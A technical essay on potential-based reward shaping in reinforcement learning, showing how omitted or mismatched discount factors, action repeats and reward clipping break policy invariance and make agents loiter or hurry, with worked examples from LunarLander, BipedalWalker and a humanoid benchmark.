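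Adding an offset to the rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged in tasks that never end, but can change it in tasks where the agent can choose when to stop. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) suggests adding an offset on the grounds that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even though the paper also warns that rewards of constant sign bias agents for or against ending an episode.

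### Reported delaying and hurrying

Published work, such as *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020), states that the shaping term must use the same discount factor as the agent's update rule. But nobody seems to have published an experiment in which researchers traced a trained agent's loitering or early quitting to a missing or mismatched γ. The reported cases of such behaviour have other causes, or several possible causes that nobody has separated.

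The best evidence for the mechanism comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's behaviour. In the adversarial version, a classifier learns to tell the agent's actions from the expert's, and its output D, a number between 0 and 1, determines the reward. If the reward is log D, it is always negative, and the agent tends to end the episode as soon as possible. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this termination bias. Positive rewards cause the opposite problem, survival bias, in which the agent tends to prolong the episode. Both biases arise because the terminal state implicitly has a reward of zero.

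*DERAIL* includes two tasks that expose the bias. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so an algorithm biased towards ending episodes does well on EarlyTerm− and badly on EarlyTerm+. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) addresses the bias by also learning a reward for the state after the episode ends. The leftover reward from a potential that never changes sign also always has the same sign, so there is good reason to expect it to make an agent delay or hurry. In shaping, setting g = γ is a simpler remedy because it removes the leftover entirely.

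The bicycle agent circled its starting point because it had no penalty for riding away from the goal. A plain difference in potential includes that penalty, even without γ, so the bicycle is weaker evidence than it may seem. The case sounds more like the delay example in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), which describes the agent as riding in small circles near the goal without ever reaching it.

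The task reward and its discount alone can also keep an agent from finishing. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) shows that when an agent minimises discounted costs, the optimal policy may cycle for ever and miss a goal that it could reach. Discounting makes the cost of an endless cycle finite, so it can be lower than the cost of reaching the goal. A discount closer to 1 may help. *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023) suggests the opposite adjustment for agents that trace nerve fibres through brain scans. Because more steps bring more reward, these agents may loop in the white matter to avoid reaching the grey matter, where the episode ends. Looping brings a temporary loss first, so a lower discount may deter it. The paper offers this as a hypothesis for why its search mostly selected discounts between 0.5 and 0.85, but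 didn't test it separately. If an agent waits beside a goal because the shaping code omits γ, neither adjustment would help, since the condition for waiting, K > R, doesn't contain γ.

The sign of the leftover reward can also rule it out as the cause of a delay. LunarLander is a standard task in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes its reward as a difference in potential that encourages the craft to reduce its speed, tilt and distance from the pad, plus a fuel penalty to discourage hovering. The potential is essentially minus a weighted sum of those quantities, so omitting γ makes hovering away from the pad less attractive. The other rewards better explain why an agent might hover. The penalty for a crash is 100, while the penalty for firing the main engine is 0.3 per frame,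 which adds up to at most 30 with a learner's discount of 0.99. An agent that cannot yet land may therefore do better by staying in the air.

*Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) uses a navigation reward with the same signs. The agent receives the reduction in its walking distance to the goal, 2.5 for arriving, and a time penalty of 0.0001 per step. If the learner's discount is 0.99, the missing γ adds a further penalty of 0.01 per step for each unit of distance. At a distance of 1, this is 100 times the stated time penalty. A designer might not notice it because it pushes the agent towards the goal. The paper found that agents failed completely without the distance term.

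*Adaptive Guidance with Reinforcement Meta-Learning* (2019) anticipates a hurrying problem in training a controller for a landing craft. It includes a positive reward term because all the other rewards are negative, and the agent would otherwise have an incentive to end the episode early by tipping the craft beyond its permitted attitude. This is a prediction about the reward, and the incentive comes from the negative rewards, not from a discount in a shaping term.

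A missing discount is more plausible as a contributing cause in rewards written by large language models. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a model write shaping code for MiniGrid tasks and trained PPO agents on it. They note that the code does not enforce the discount correction, and that bonuses repeated on every step can favour longer episodes or delayed endings. On a small grid with lava, average success fell from 64.4 per cent without shaping to 38.2 per cent with the model's first attempt. But we can't tell from the results how much harm, if any, the missing γ did, because the generated rewards also contained other terms that were not potential-based, and the main faults found in the audit were bonuses that accumulated and misunderstandings of the environment's interface.

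Loitering can occur even when the discounts match, as it did in the failed 5 × 5-view runs of Khabibullaev and Dandekar. Without shaping, no run with that view failed. After they shifted the potential by 1, so that the agent lost a little reward by standing still, 2 of 10 runs still failed, compared with 3 before. The average share of test episodes with loops was 0.47, compared with 0.41. These runs are too few to show a difference in either direction. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that the critic may be unable to learn the shifted values from such a small view, or that the reward normaliser may distort the scale of the shaping, but they tested neither explanation.

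## Undiscounted potential differences in published environments and code

In LunarLander, the spacecraft task from the previous section, γ is missing from a single line of code. After every frame, Klimov's *lunar_lander.py*, part of OpenAI's Gym library, computes a number called `shaping`. The reward is the change in `shaping` since the previous frame, minus a fuel penalty. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium is a standard API for reinforcement learning* describes Gymnasium, the library most people would install today, as a maintained fork of Gym. Gymnasium's version of the task is now v3, but the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* lists no v3 changes to the reward.

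### LunarLander

The potential has four parts:

- minus 100 times the distance from the centre of the landing pad
- minus 100 times the speed
- minus 100 times the tilt, in radians
- plus 10 for each leg that touches the ground

Distance and speed are in the scaled units that the agent observes. The pad is at zero, the sides of the screen are at −1 and 1, and the craft starts at a height of 1.41. Its potential there is −141, before any speed counts against it. Since the code uses g = 1, a learner with γ = 0.99 receives a leftover reward of 0.01Φ(s′) per frame:

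| Position of the craft | Potential | Leftover per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Starting height, ignoring speed | −141 | −1.41 |
| At rest on both legs, halfway from the pad's centre to the side of the screen | −30 | −0.30 |
| At rest on both legs at the edge of the pad | 0 | 0 |
| At rest on both legs at the centre of the pad | 20 | 0.20 |

(The three resting positions assume level ground at the height of the pad.)

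At the start, the leftover is negative and nearly five times the size of the 0.3-point penalty for firing the main engine for one frame. It turns positive only when the craft is on the pad. An agent has no reason to linger there, because coming to rest earns 100 points and waiting only reduces their discounted value.

The last frame departs from exact shaping in another way. When the craft crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest, the code replaces that frame's reward with −100 or +100. (The Farama Foundation calls this an additional reward in another edition of the same documentation page, but the code overwrites the existing reward.) With a terminal potential of zero, exact shaping would subtract the craft's last potential here. The code doesn't, so that potential remains in the episode's total. A landing at the centre of the pad therefore scores about 20 + 141 + 100, minus fuel. According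 to a comment in the code, its hand-written controller loses about 30 points to fuel when landing, which gives a total of about 231, above the 200 at which the task counts as solved.

The code breaks the theorem's conditions twice, by omitting γ and by leaving the terminal potential nonzero, but correcting both would remove the incentive to land on the pad. The craft gets its 100 points for coming to rest anywhere. Only the distance term in the potential favours the pad, since a craft that settles halfway to the side of the screen ends with 50 points less than one at the centre. With both corrections, the best policy would depend only on the 100 points and the fuel penalty, so the craft would land somewhere safe as quickly and with as little fuel as possible.

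The scores would also stop making sense. With γ = 0.99 in the formula, a craft that hovered at its starting height would gain 1.41 points per frame, or 1,410 over the 1,000-frame time limit. Main-engine penalties would subtract at most 300, so the craft would score over 1,100 without landing.

### BipedalWalker

In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot has to cross uneven ground. The library *gmgn 0.4.3*, which reimplements the task in the Rust programming language and is written to match Gymnasium's version, uses the potential

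Φ = 130x/30 − 5 × |angle of the hull|,

where x is the horizontal position of the robot's body. The reward is the plain difference in potential minus a small charge for motor torque. A fall replaces it with −100. Reaching the far end brings no bonus, and the more than 300 points that the Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker* gives for walking the whole course all come from the difference in potential.

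Without the potential difference, the reward consists only of penalties for falling and for effort, and neither gives the robot an incentive to go anywhere. Exact shaping would not change the best policy for those two terms, which is to stay upright with as little torque as possible.

The formula for the leftover reward also shows that this reward defines the task in this environment rather than distorting it. The correct part of the shaping telescopes to −Φ(s_0), so while the episode lasts, the incentive to advance comes entirely from the leftover, which reaches about 3.8 points per step near the far end.

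### When the omission is a bug

Policy invariance means that a reward has the same optimal policies with the shaping term as without it. In LunarLander and BipedalWalker, nobody proposes to solve the version without the term. The difference in potential is part of the task reward r, so there is no earlier optimum to preserve. The same is true of the navigation reward in the previous section, which gives credit for every reduction in walking distance, as long as researchers treat it as the definition of the task.

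A researcher can also safely add an exact shaping term to LunarLander's own reward. The theorem holds for any r, including one that contains an undiscounted difference, so the agent's best policy will still be the best policy for LunarLander as published.

Both pieces of code above call the potential `shaping`, although it defines the task. In a variant of LunarLander, the same term can be used as actual shaping. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander* splits the reward into the 100 points gained for landing or lost for crashing, a "shaping reward", and separate fuel penalties for the main and side engines. Suppose someone defines the task by the outcome and the fuel penalties, then adds the "shaping reward" to speed up learning. The task without shaping now has its own optimum, which both the missing γ and the overwritten last frame can change. If that person's paper cites the 1999 theorem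 to say that the shaping is harmless, the theorem doesn't support that claim, even if the trained agent lands well.

If a paper's reported score includes the difference in potential, the difference is probably part of the task. If the score leaves it out and the paper says it only guides learning, the next state's potential needs to be multiplied by γ.

### The humanoid benchmark

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues report their results without the shaping terms, so it matters whether shaping preserves the optimal policy. They trained a simulated MIT Humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds, using PPO with γ = 0.99. The robot's arms were fixed and the policy controlled ten leg joints. The baseline reward had terms for matching the commanded forward, sideways and turning speeds, and penalties for jerky movement, high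 torque and falls.

They added three terms to this baseline reward to describe good posture: an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres, and legs that are symmetrical and don't twist. They used each term in two ways. Direct shaping adds the term's value to the reward at every step. Potential-based shaping treats the value as a potential and rewards changes in it. They trained ten policies with each kind of shaping and ten with the baseline reward alone.

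All three versions learned to run within 1,000 training iterations. Potential-based shaping reached a slightly higher baseline reward slightly sooner, but Jeon and colleagues call the gain marginal. Its runs also varied less, with a final variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline. Robots trained on the baseline reward alone tended to run with their legs turned inward and often fell while turning. Both kinds of shaping corrected these problems. Direct shaping kept the robot at a height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while the potential-based version ran at 0.639 metres.

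Jeon and colleagues got their main finding by varying the weight of one posture term at a time, from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With direct shaping, a high weight often led the robot to favor posture over running, especially when the term rewarded an upright body, because a running robot has to lean and sway. Potential-based shaping gave similar results across the range, so they recommend it mainly for ease of tuning.

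Jeon and colleagues print the shaping formula with γ, both in the text and in the table of rewards, but in their experiments they set γ to 1 in the shaping term and kept it at 0.99 in PPO. They explain in a short passage among the results that discounting the potentials could make learning unstable, and they cite an earlier study by Grześ and Kudenko for the reasons. They acknowledge that policy invariance is "technically sacrificed" and report that training was faster and more stable as a result, but they give no learning curves for the discounted version. Anyone who reimplements the method from the printed formula will train on a different reward from the one used in the experiments.

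Each posture term is a sum of exponentials between 0 and 1, and together they can reach at most 6 at the tuned weights. Leaving out γ therefore adds at most 0.06 per step. By the bound derived earlier, a policy that is optimal under this reward can lose at most 6 points of discounted baseline reward, provided the code gives terminal states a potential of zero. The omission removes the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy, but the possible loss is small compared with the reward for perfect speed tracking, which is 15 per step, or 1,500 in total when discounted.

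The leftover also offers a partial explanation for the main finding. Direct shaping pays Φ at every step and the leftover pays 0.01Φ, so the plain difference affects the best policy in the same way as direct shaping at a hundredth of the weight. The sweep then compares these ranges:

| Posture term | Weight per step, direct shaping | Weight per step, leftover of the potential-based version |
|---|---|---|
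| Upright body | 0.5 to 50 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Height | 0.2 to 20 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Joints | 0.1 to 10 | 0.001 to 0.1 |

Even at its highest setting, the potential-based version pays no more for posture itself than direct shaping does at its lowest. It would be surprising if it distorted the running as much. To find out how much the potential-based form itself contributed, one would have to run direct shaping at a hundredth of the weight, which has the same best policy. Jeon and colleagues didn't include such a run. (These figures take the printed weights at face value. If the training code also multiplies some terms by the length of a time step, 0.01 seconds, and not others, the proportions could shift a hundredfold.)

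Over T steps, plain potential differences average (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0))/T. If the potential is bounded, this approaches zero as T grows for any policy, whether or not the shaping has changed the best policy. Jeon and colleagues report that the potential-based rewards stayed centred on zero during training, while the direct rewards soon approached their maximum. This is weaker evidence for the theory of policy invariance than they suggest.

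### In teaching and in generated code

Students may have heard in a course on shaping that γ is optional. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides from Brown University, gives the formula with the discount and goes through the proof of invariance, but a line under the later heading "Use in practice" reads "Sometimes the discount is skipped". The slide doesn't include the consequences of skipping it, though a lecturer may well have explained them aloud.

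Parr introduces the idea through the undiscounted case, in which the shaping rewards around any cycle should add up to zero. This helps explain why the bicycle went in circles, but it also makes the plain difference look sufficient, because the plain difference passes this test for every potential. The lap of the four rooms passes it too, although discounting leaves the robot 0.059 better off.

Language models that write reward code don't reliably include the discount either, as in the MiniGrid experiments from the previous section. But Wang and colleagues cite potential-based shaping only as a contrast and say that the generated rewards have no guarantee of invariance, so the omission doesn't invalidate any claim in their paper. They judge the rewards by whether agents complete the task.

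By that standard, some of the rewards did very well. On DoorKey-8×8, where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, the success rate was 2.3 per cent without shaping and 97.6 per cent after the model revised its code in response to short training runs. It isn't clear how much the revisions contributed. When Wang and colleagues gave the model the same information about the task and common faults for its first attempt, none of six comparisons showed a reliable advantage for revising.

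The revision process has no step that checks for a missing γ. It tracks the average shaped reward and the success rate, and it warns the model when the reward is high but success is low. This warning could catch an agent that stays beside the goal, but it wouldn't distinguish a wrong discount from a bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly.

The model would also have had trouble writing the correct formula, because the function it writes doesn't receive the learner's discount, which is 0.99 in these experiments. The inputs are the observation, the action, the environment's reward, two flags for the end of an episode, a dictionary of facts such as the agent's position, and a store for values from earlier steps. The code can use the store to save the last potential and compute a difference, but the model would have to hard-code a discount that might not match the learner's.

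## How the shaping discount drifts away from the learner's

Even when the shaping code includes γ, its value can differ from the learner's because it is out of date, or because it is correct for a single frame but not for a whole decision.

### Which discount counts

Papers usually describe the γ in the shaping term as the discount of the task. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, says that discounting the potentials with "the original discount factor" leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In practice, though, a project may have two discount factors, since researchers often train with 0.99 and then judge the agent by the undiscounted sum of its rewards, which amounts to a discount of 1.

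The critic's one-step error shows which of them the shaping term needs. Let V be the critic's estimate for the task without shaping, and δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) its error. Exact shaping lowers all values by the potential, so take V − Φ as the critic for the shaped task. If the code multiplies Φ(s′) by g, the error becomes

```
δ′  =  r + gΦ(s′) − Φ(s)  +  γ[ V(s′) − Φ(s′) ]  −  [ V(s) − Φ(s) ]
    =  r + γV(s′) − V(s)  +  (g − γ)Φ(s′)
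    =  δ  +  (g − γ)Φ(s′)
```

When the shaping discount g equals the learner's discount γ, the error is the same as without shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use this identity for PPO. Any mismatch between g and γ adds exactly the leftover reward to the error. The γ in these lines is the discount by which the learner multiplies the value of the next state, and the evaluation discount does not appear in them.

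In room D of the four rooms, the best policy is worth 10 and the potential is 3. Staying for one step gives an error of 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.10. With exact shaping, the reward is −0.03 and the critic's value is 7, so the error is still −0.10. If γ is missing from the shaping code, the reward is 0 and the error is −0.07, so staying looks 0.03 better than it is.

In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) aim to maximise the undiscounted sum of rewards, and they treat γ only as a way to make the learner's estimates less noisy. A programmer who matched the shaping term to that aim would use the undiscounted difference in potential. But the learner's updates use advantages discounted by γ, which the shaping term leaves unchanged only if it includes γ too.

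*Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves policy invariance for the plain difference in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with γ = 1 in deterministic tasks of limited length. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) uses the same difference for agents that maximise their average reward per step. Anyone who copies this formula into a learner with γ = 0.99 leaves out the γ that should multiply Φ(s′).

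Matching g to the learner's discount preserves the optimal policies only for the discounted problem the learner is solving. The best policy at a discount of 0.99 may still have a poor undiscounted score, with or without shaping.

### How the two discounts come apart

The simplest case is a wrapper with 0.99 written into it and a learner that somebody else has configured. A search over γ then makes matters worse. Such searches are routine: Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tuned the discount separately for each of their simulated robots, and Schulman and colleagues got their best results with discounts of 0.96 to 0.99 for balancing a pole and 0.99 to 0.995 for a walking biped. Suppose the wrapper keeps its 0.99 while a search tries four values:

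| Learner's discount | Leftover per step, per unit of potential | Leftover total for staying at potential K for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.8K |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.995 | −0.005 | −K |
| 0.999 | −0.009 | −9K |

The search now compares four reward functions as well as four discounts. Only the learner at 0.99 gets correct shaping, which gives it an unfair advantage. A researcher could easily conclude that 0.999 is too high for the task when the wrapper is at fault, and the result would even seem to confirm the constant.

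A schedule that changes γ during training can reverse the error partway through. If γ rises from 0.95 to 0.999 while the shaping discount g stays at 0.99 and the potentials are positive, the agent gains by delaying until γ reaches 0.99 and by hurrying after γ passes it. The shaping is correct only briefly, when γ equals g. Someone who checked just the final settings would find only the second error.

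Stored rewards can cause a mismatch even when the programmer updates the wrapper. Many learners, including most modern versions of Q-learning, train on past transitions kept in a replay buffer. If the buffer stores r + F as one number, that number still contains the old discount. If γ and the wrapper's discount have both changed from 0.99 to 0.999 and half of the transitions in the buffer are old, the average error in the shaping reward is −0.0045Φ(s′) per step. This adds up to −4.5K in the discounted return of an agent that stays at potential K. The error fades as new transitions replace the old ones, which takes a million steps in a buffer of a million transitions, but it is permanent in a fixed dataset of shaped rewards.

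Some learners have no single discount to match. *Q(γ_H)* (2026) describes a form of Q-learning that keeps several sets of Q-values, with discounts from 0.70 to 0.99, and mixes them in proportions that vary with the state. On Mountain Car, the average discount in the mixture ranged from 0.773 in some states to 0.951 in others. If a wrapper sends the same shaped reward to every set, its shaping discount g can match only one of them. With g = 0.99, the Q-values with discount 0.70 receive an extra 0.29Φ(s′) per step. With g = 0.70, the Q-values with discount 0.99 receive an extra −0.29Φ(s′) per step, which adds up to a discounted total of −29K for an agent that stays where the potential is K.

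The average discount wouldn't work either, because each set of Q-values has a target of its own, with its own γ. Each therefore needs its own shaping term. Every Q-value in state s then falls by the same Φ(s). So does any weighted average of them, provided that the weights add up to one and don't depend on the action. (Reward normalisers have yet another discount, which causes separate problems.)

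### Repeated actions

The two discounts can differ even when both files say 0.99. In many video games and robot simulations, the agent chooses an action once every few frames and a wrapper repeats it in between. Suppose it repeats each action for four frames and adds up the rewards, and the shaping code runs inside it, on every frame. Number the potentials at the start and after each frame from Φ_0 to Φ_4:

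```
sum of the four shaping terms  =  0.99Φ_4 − Φ_0 − 0.01(Φ_1 + Φ_2 + Φ_3)
correct term for the decision  =  0.99Φ_4 − Φ_0
```

The learner discounts by 0.99 per decision, so the correct shaping term when the potential is steady is −0.01Φ, but the learner receives −0.04Φ. The error is −0.03Φ per decision, which gives a discounted total of −3K for an agent that stays at potential K forever. That is three times the size of the error from omitting γ in a task without repeated actions, and it has the opposite sign.

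Omitting γ would do less harm here. The four plain differences add up to Φ_4 − Φ_0, which exceeds the correct shaping term by only 0.01Φ_4. A programmer who tried both versions might well keep the formula without γ, even though it is wrong, because it trains better than the one that looks right.

The easiest fix is to place the shaping wrapper outside the action-repeat wrapper. The shaping wrapper then receives only the states in which the agent makes a decision, and one factor of 0.99 per decision is correct.

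Some learners discount by time instead, so that longer actions count for more. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1998), in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, extended reinforcement learning to what they call options, courses of behaviour such as picking up an object, which may take many steps. If γ is the discount per time step and an action lasts k steps, the learner multiplies the value of the next decision state by γ^k. The shaping term must do the same:

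F = γ^kΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s′ is the state in which the action ends, and k is the number of steps it took that time. The formula holds because the shaping terms for those steps, discounted by 1, γ, γ² and so on, telescope to these two potentials. With four frames discounted at 0.99 per frame, γ^k is about 0.9606, so the correct penalty at a constant potential is about 0.0394Φ. The undiscounted sum, 0.04Φ, is close enough for this learner, with a total error of only about −0.015K, but it is badly wrong for a learner that discounts by 0.99 per decision.

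Using γ as the shaping discount for every action, whatever its length, can make an agent prefer a slower route. Suppose two options lead to the same state s′, one in 2 steps and the other in 10, with no task reward on the way, and the shaping after s′ is correct. At γ = 0.99, the quick option should be better by (0.99² − 0.99¹⁰)V(s′), or about 0.076V(s′). With the shaping discount fixed at γ, its advantage becomes about 0.076(V(s′) − Φ(s′)). This is negative if the designer's potential Φ overestimates the value of s′, so the agent takes the slow option.

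In *Potential Based Reward Shaping for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gao and Toni (2015) combined shaping with MAXQ, a method that splits a task into subtasks. They proved that their algorithm converges under certain conditions, and in their experiments it could converge even with misleading heuristics.

### Two discounts on purpose

Two well-known methods benefit from using one discount for shaping and another for adding up rewards. The first is generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues introduced and PPO uses to judge how good an action was. It sums the critic's one-step errors with weights 1, γλ, (γλ)² and so on, where λ is a second setting between 0 and 1.

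Schulman and colleagues point out that the one-step error r + γV(s′) − V(s) is a shaped reward with the critic's V as the potential. Their estimator shapes with γ but discounts with the smaller γλ, so (γ − γλ)V(s′) is left over at every step.

This leftover has a purpose. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the values in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's runs, the estimator gives substantial weight to only about 17 future steps instead of 100. That makes it less noisy, because it ignores most of the chance events that happen long after the action. The leftover pays for what the steeper discount cuts off. For the current policy, the true values satisfy

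V(s) = E[ r + γ(1 − λ)V(s′) + γλV(s′) ],

so if the critic is accurate, the leftover γ(1 − λ)V(s′) replaces exactly the missing part of the future. If the critic is wrong, the estimate has a bias, and a lower λ makes it depend more on the critic. Lowering γ is different, since it moves the estimate away from the undiscounted objective even with a perfect critic.

Intermediate values of λ worked best in the experiments, with the best results at 0.92 to 0.99 for pole balancing (21 random seeds) and 0.96 to 0.99 for the biped (nine runs). Schulman and colleagues found that λ = 0, which relies on the critic's estimate after a single step, gave too much bias and poor performance.

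The critic's values still use γ, so none of this justifies using γλ in the code for a designer's potential. With the settings above, g = γλ would be 0.9405, and the leftover for staying at potential K would total about −5K.

Cheng and colleagues go further and change the learner's problem itself. Their method, HuRL, starts from a heuristic h, which is a guess at the best achievable return from each state. The learner uses a reduced discount λγ and receives

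r + (γ − λγ)h(s′).

This added reward is exactly the leftover from a discount mismatch. Cheng and colleagues show that shaping with the full γ and learning with λγ gives an equivalent problem, because the two rewards differ only by λγh(s′) − h(s), a correct shaping term for the reduced discount. At λ = 0, the agent looks one step ahead and relies on h for the rest. Training raises λ towards 1, where the agent solves the original task without h.

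This introduces a bias that depends on h. The bias is zero for every λ if h is the true optimal value. If h is within ε of that value in every state, up to an additive constant, the best policy for the modified problem loses at most ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)² in the original one. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, that bound is about 35ε, so a small error in h can matter a good deal.

In the paper's toy example, a chain of ten states, halving the discount without a heuristic made the agent shortsighted. Using a purely random policy's values as the heuristic h restored the best behaviour, because those values rose and fell along the chain as the true values did. Using the shortsighted policy's values didn't restore it at the same λ, even though that policy earned more from the start state than the random one.

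Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL on five simulated robot tasks with 30 random seeds each. HuRL generally learned faster than the same algorithm without a heuristic, although the gain on one task was small and on another it may have settled on a worse policy. Exact shaping did worse than no shaping, which they attribute to the changed scale of the rewards and the full horizon over which the learner still had to plan. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule kept λ close to 0.95 throughout, so the deliberate mismatch was still present when training ended. Constant values above 0.98 performed worse.

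A programmer can produce the same mathematics by mistyping a discount. If the shaping discount g is above the learner's discount γ and below 1, the faulty reward is equivalent to HuRL on a task with discount g, with the designer's potential as the heuristic. For g = 0.999 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss is 100ε. That would be tolerable if the potential were an excellent estimate of the optimal return at discount 0.999, but a designer who believes in policy invariance has no reason to make it one. A scaled distance to the goal is usually good enough for exact shaping but may be a poor estimate of that return. When g is below γ, the equivalence to HuRL fails because λ would have to be greater than 1.

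In generalised advantage estimation, the bias shrinks as the critic improves, and in HuRL it disappears as λ reaches 1. Neither a better critic nor a higher λ reduces the leftover shaping term in a faulty wrapper, because that term is part of the reward the critic learns from. A better critic only predicts the wrong objective more accurately.

### Keeping the discounts equal

The most reliable repair is to take the shaping term out of the wrapper and compute it where the learner builds its target. For Q-learning, this gives

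```
target  =  r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′,a′)
        =  r − Φ(s) + γ[ Φ(s′) + max Q(s′,a′) ]
```

The second line has only one γ, so the shaping discount and the learner's can't differ. If s′ is terminal, the bracket is zero. If the episode ended only because it reached a time limit and the learner bootstraps from the last state, the bracket stays. For an action that lasts k steps, γ becomes γ^k. A learner with several discounts applies the line once for each, and a discount schedule needs no extra code because the line always uses the current γ. In PPO, the same change applies to the critic's one-step error, before the weighting by γλ, and to the returns used to train the critic.

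If the shaping has to stay in a wrapper, the wrapper should take γ from the learner's configuration and have no default, so that a missing value stops the program. If γ follows a schedule, the learner also has to pass each new value to the wrapper. PPO collects a batch of experience before it updates, so γ should change only after the update on one batch and before collection of the next begins. Otherwise the batch contains rewards shaped for a discount that the learner no longer uses.

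If the buffer stores rewards shaped with g, adding (γ − g)Φ(s′) to each one corrects it exactly when γ changes. For a change from 0.99 to 0.995, the correction is 0.005Φ(s′). This works only if the buffer keeps s′ or its potential and, after several changes of γ, if it is known which g each reward contains. It is simpler to store r unshaped and compute the shaping term when the learner samples the transition.

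Buffers that store a discounted sum of several steps' rewards are harder to fix, because the old γ also weights the task rewards. The learner then has to recompute the sum from the individual rewards.

Published methods already recompute rewards for other reasons. HuRL stores unmodified transitions and sets both the reward and the learner's discount from the current λ in each iteration. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) trains a potential on a vision language model's preferences between pairs of images, and recomputes the shaped rewards in the replay buffer whenever the potential is retrained.

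A changing potential is harder to handle than a changing discount. Bahrpeyma warns that one has to recompute both Φ(s) and Φ(s′) with the same version of the potential, since an old Φ(s) and a new Φ(s′) no longer telescope. Even then, the critic's target moves, because its values have to shift with every new potential. When only γ changes, Φ stays the same, and shaping still lowers the critic's values by Φ(s). The critic has to learn the task's values under the new discount, but it would have to do that without shaping too.

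## Clipping the reward after shaping is added

A shaping term with the right discount can still fail if the code clips the reward before the learner receives it. Clipping replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest end of that range.

Reward clipping comes from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), in which Mnih and colleagues trained the same algorithm with the same settings on seven games whose scores differ widely in scale. During training, they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This limited the size of the learner's errors and made it easier to use one learning rate for all the games. They tested the agents on the unmodified games and warned that clipping could hurt performance because the agent can't tell large rewards from small ones.

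*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) gives an example from Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a ghost is worth far more than eating a pellet, but both are worth 1 after clipping. The paper also compares a refined version of the Atari agent with and without clipping. The agent did worse on some games without clipping because removing it changes the problem.

### Which code still clips

Current libraries differ in whether they clip Atari rewards by default. Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers* documents a wrapper that clips by default. EnvPool, which runs many environments in parallel, has the same option off by default. The environments in the Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* also have clipping off by default, to match Gymnasium's Atari preprocessing. Someone who moves a game with shaped rewards from EnvPool to Stable-Baselines3 may therefore start clipping those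 rewards without changing the shaping code.

PPO doesn't seem to need reward clipping. *DNA* (2022), which introduces a two-network variant of PPO, left clipping out of its Atari experiments because the agent might then optimise something other than the game's true rewards. For both PPO and the new variant, clipping had no advantage over normalising the rewards.

"Clipping" refers to two different operations. The Atari wrapper in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers* returns the sign of the reward (−1, 0 or 1), as does EnvPool. The general-purpose wrappers in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.transform_reward* and PyTorch's *RewardClipping* limit the reward to a range the user chooses. Atari scores are whole numbers, so taking the sign gives the same result as clipping to the range from −1 to 1. Adding a shaping term usually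 makes the reward fractional. Clipping to that range leaves a reward of 0.01 unchanged, but taking the sign changes it to 1.

### Why the shaping terms no longer cancel

Telescoping works because each state's potential is added on the step into the state and subtracted on the step out. Multiplying every reward by the same number scales both terms equally, so they still cancel. How much clipping changes a reward depends on the reward's size, so clipping can shrink a large loss while leaving smaller gains unchanged, and then the potentials no longer cancel.

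This is what happens on a lap of the four rooms, with potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3 and γ = 0.99:

| Move | Shaping term | After clipping to [−1, 1] | Weight in the return | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.990000 |
| B to C | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.970200 |
| C to D | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.9801 | 0.950697 |
| D to A | −3 | −1 | 0.970299 | −0.970299 |

The lap earned zero under exact shaping. It now earns about 1.94, and circling forever earns about 49.

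If the exit is worth 1, leaving D gives 1 − 3 = −2, which the clip turns into −1. Walking straight out then earns 1.94 in total, the same as one lap, but after a lap the robot can start another. A bigger reward at the exit wouldn't help much. The clip limits the reward for each step to 1, so walking out can never earn more than 3.88.

To see where the 1.94 comes from, let e be the amount by which clipping changes the reward on a step:

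```
e  =  clip(r + F)  −  (r + F)

clipped return  =  original return  −  Φ(s_0)
                   +  e_0 + γe_1 + γ²e_2 + …
```

This again assumes that the episode reaches a terminal state or never ends. On the lap, e is 2 on the last move and 0 on the others, so its discounted value is 2 × 0.970299, or about 1.94. This is the robot's entire gain from the lap, and it comes from the part of the loss that clipping removes.

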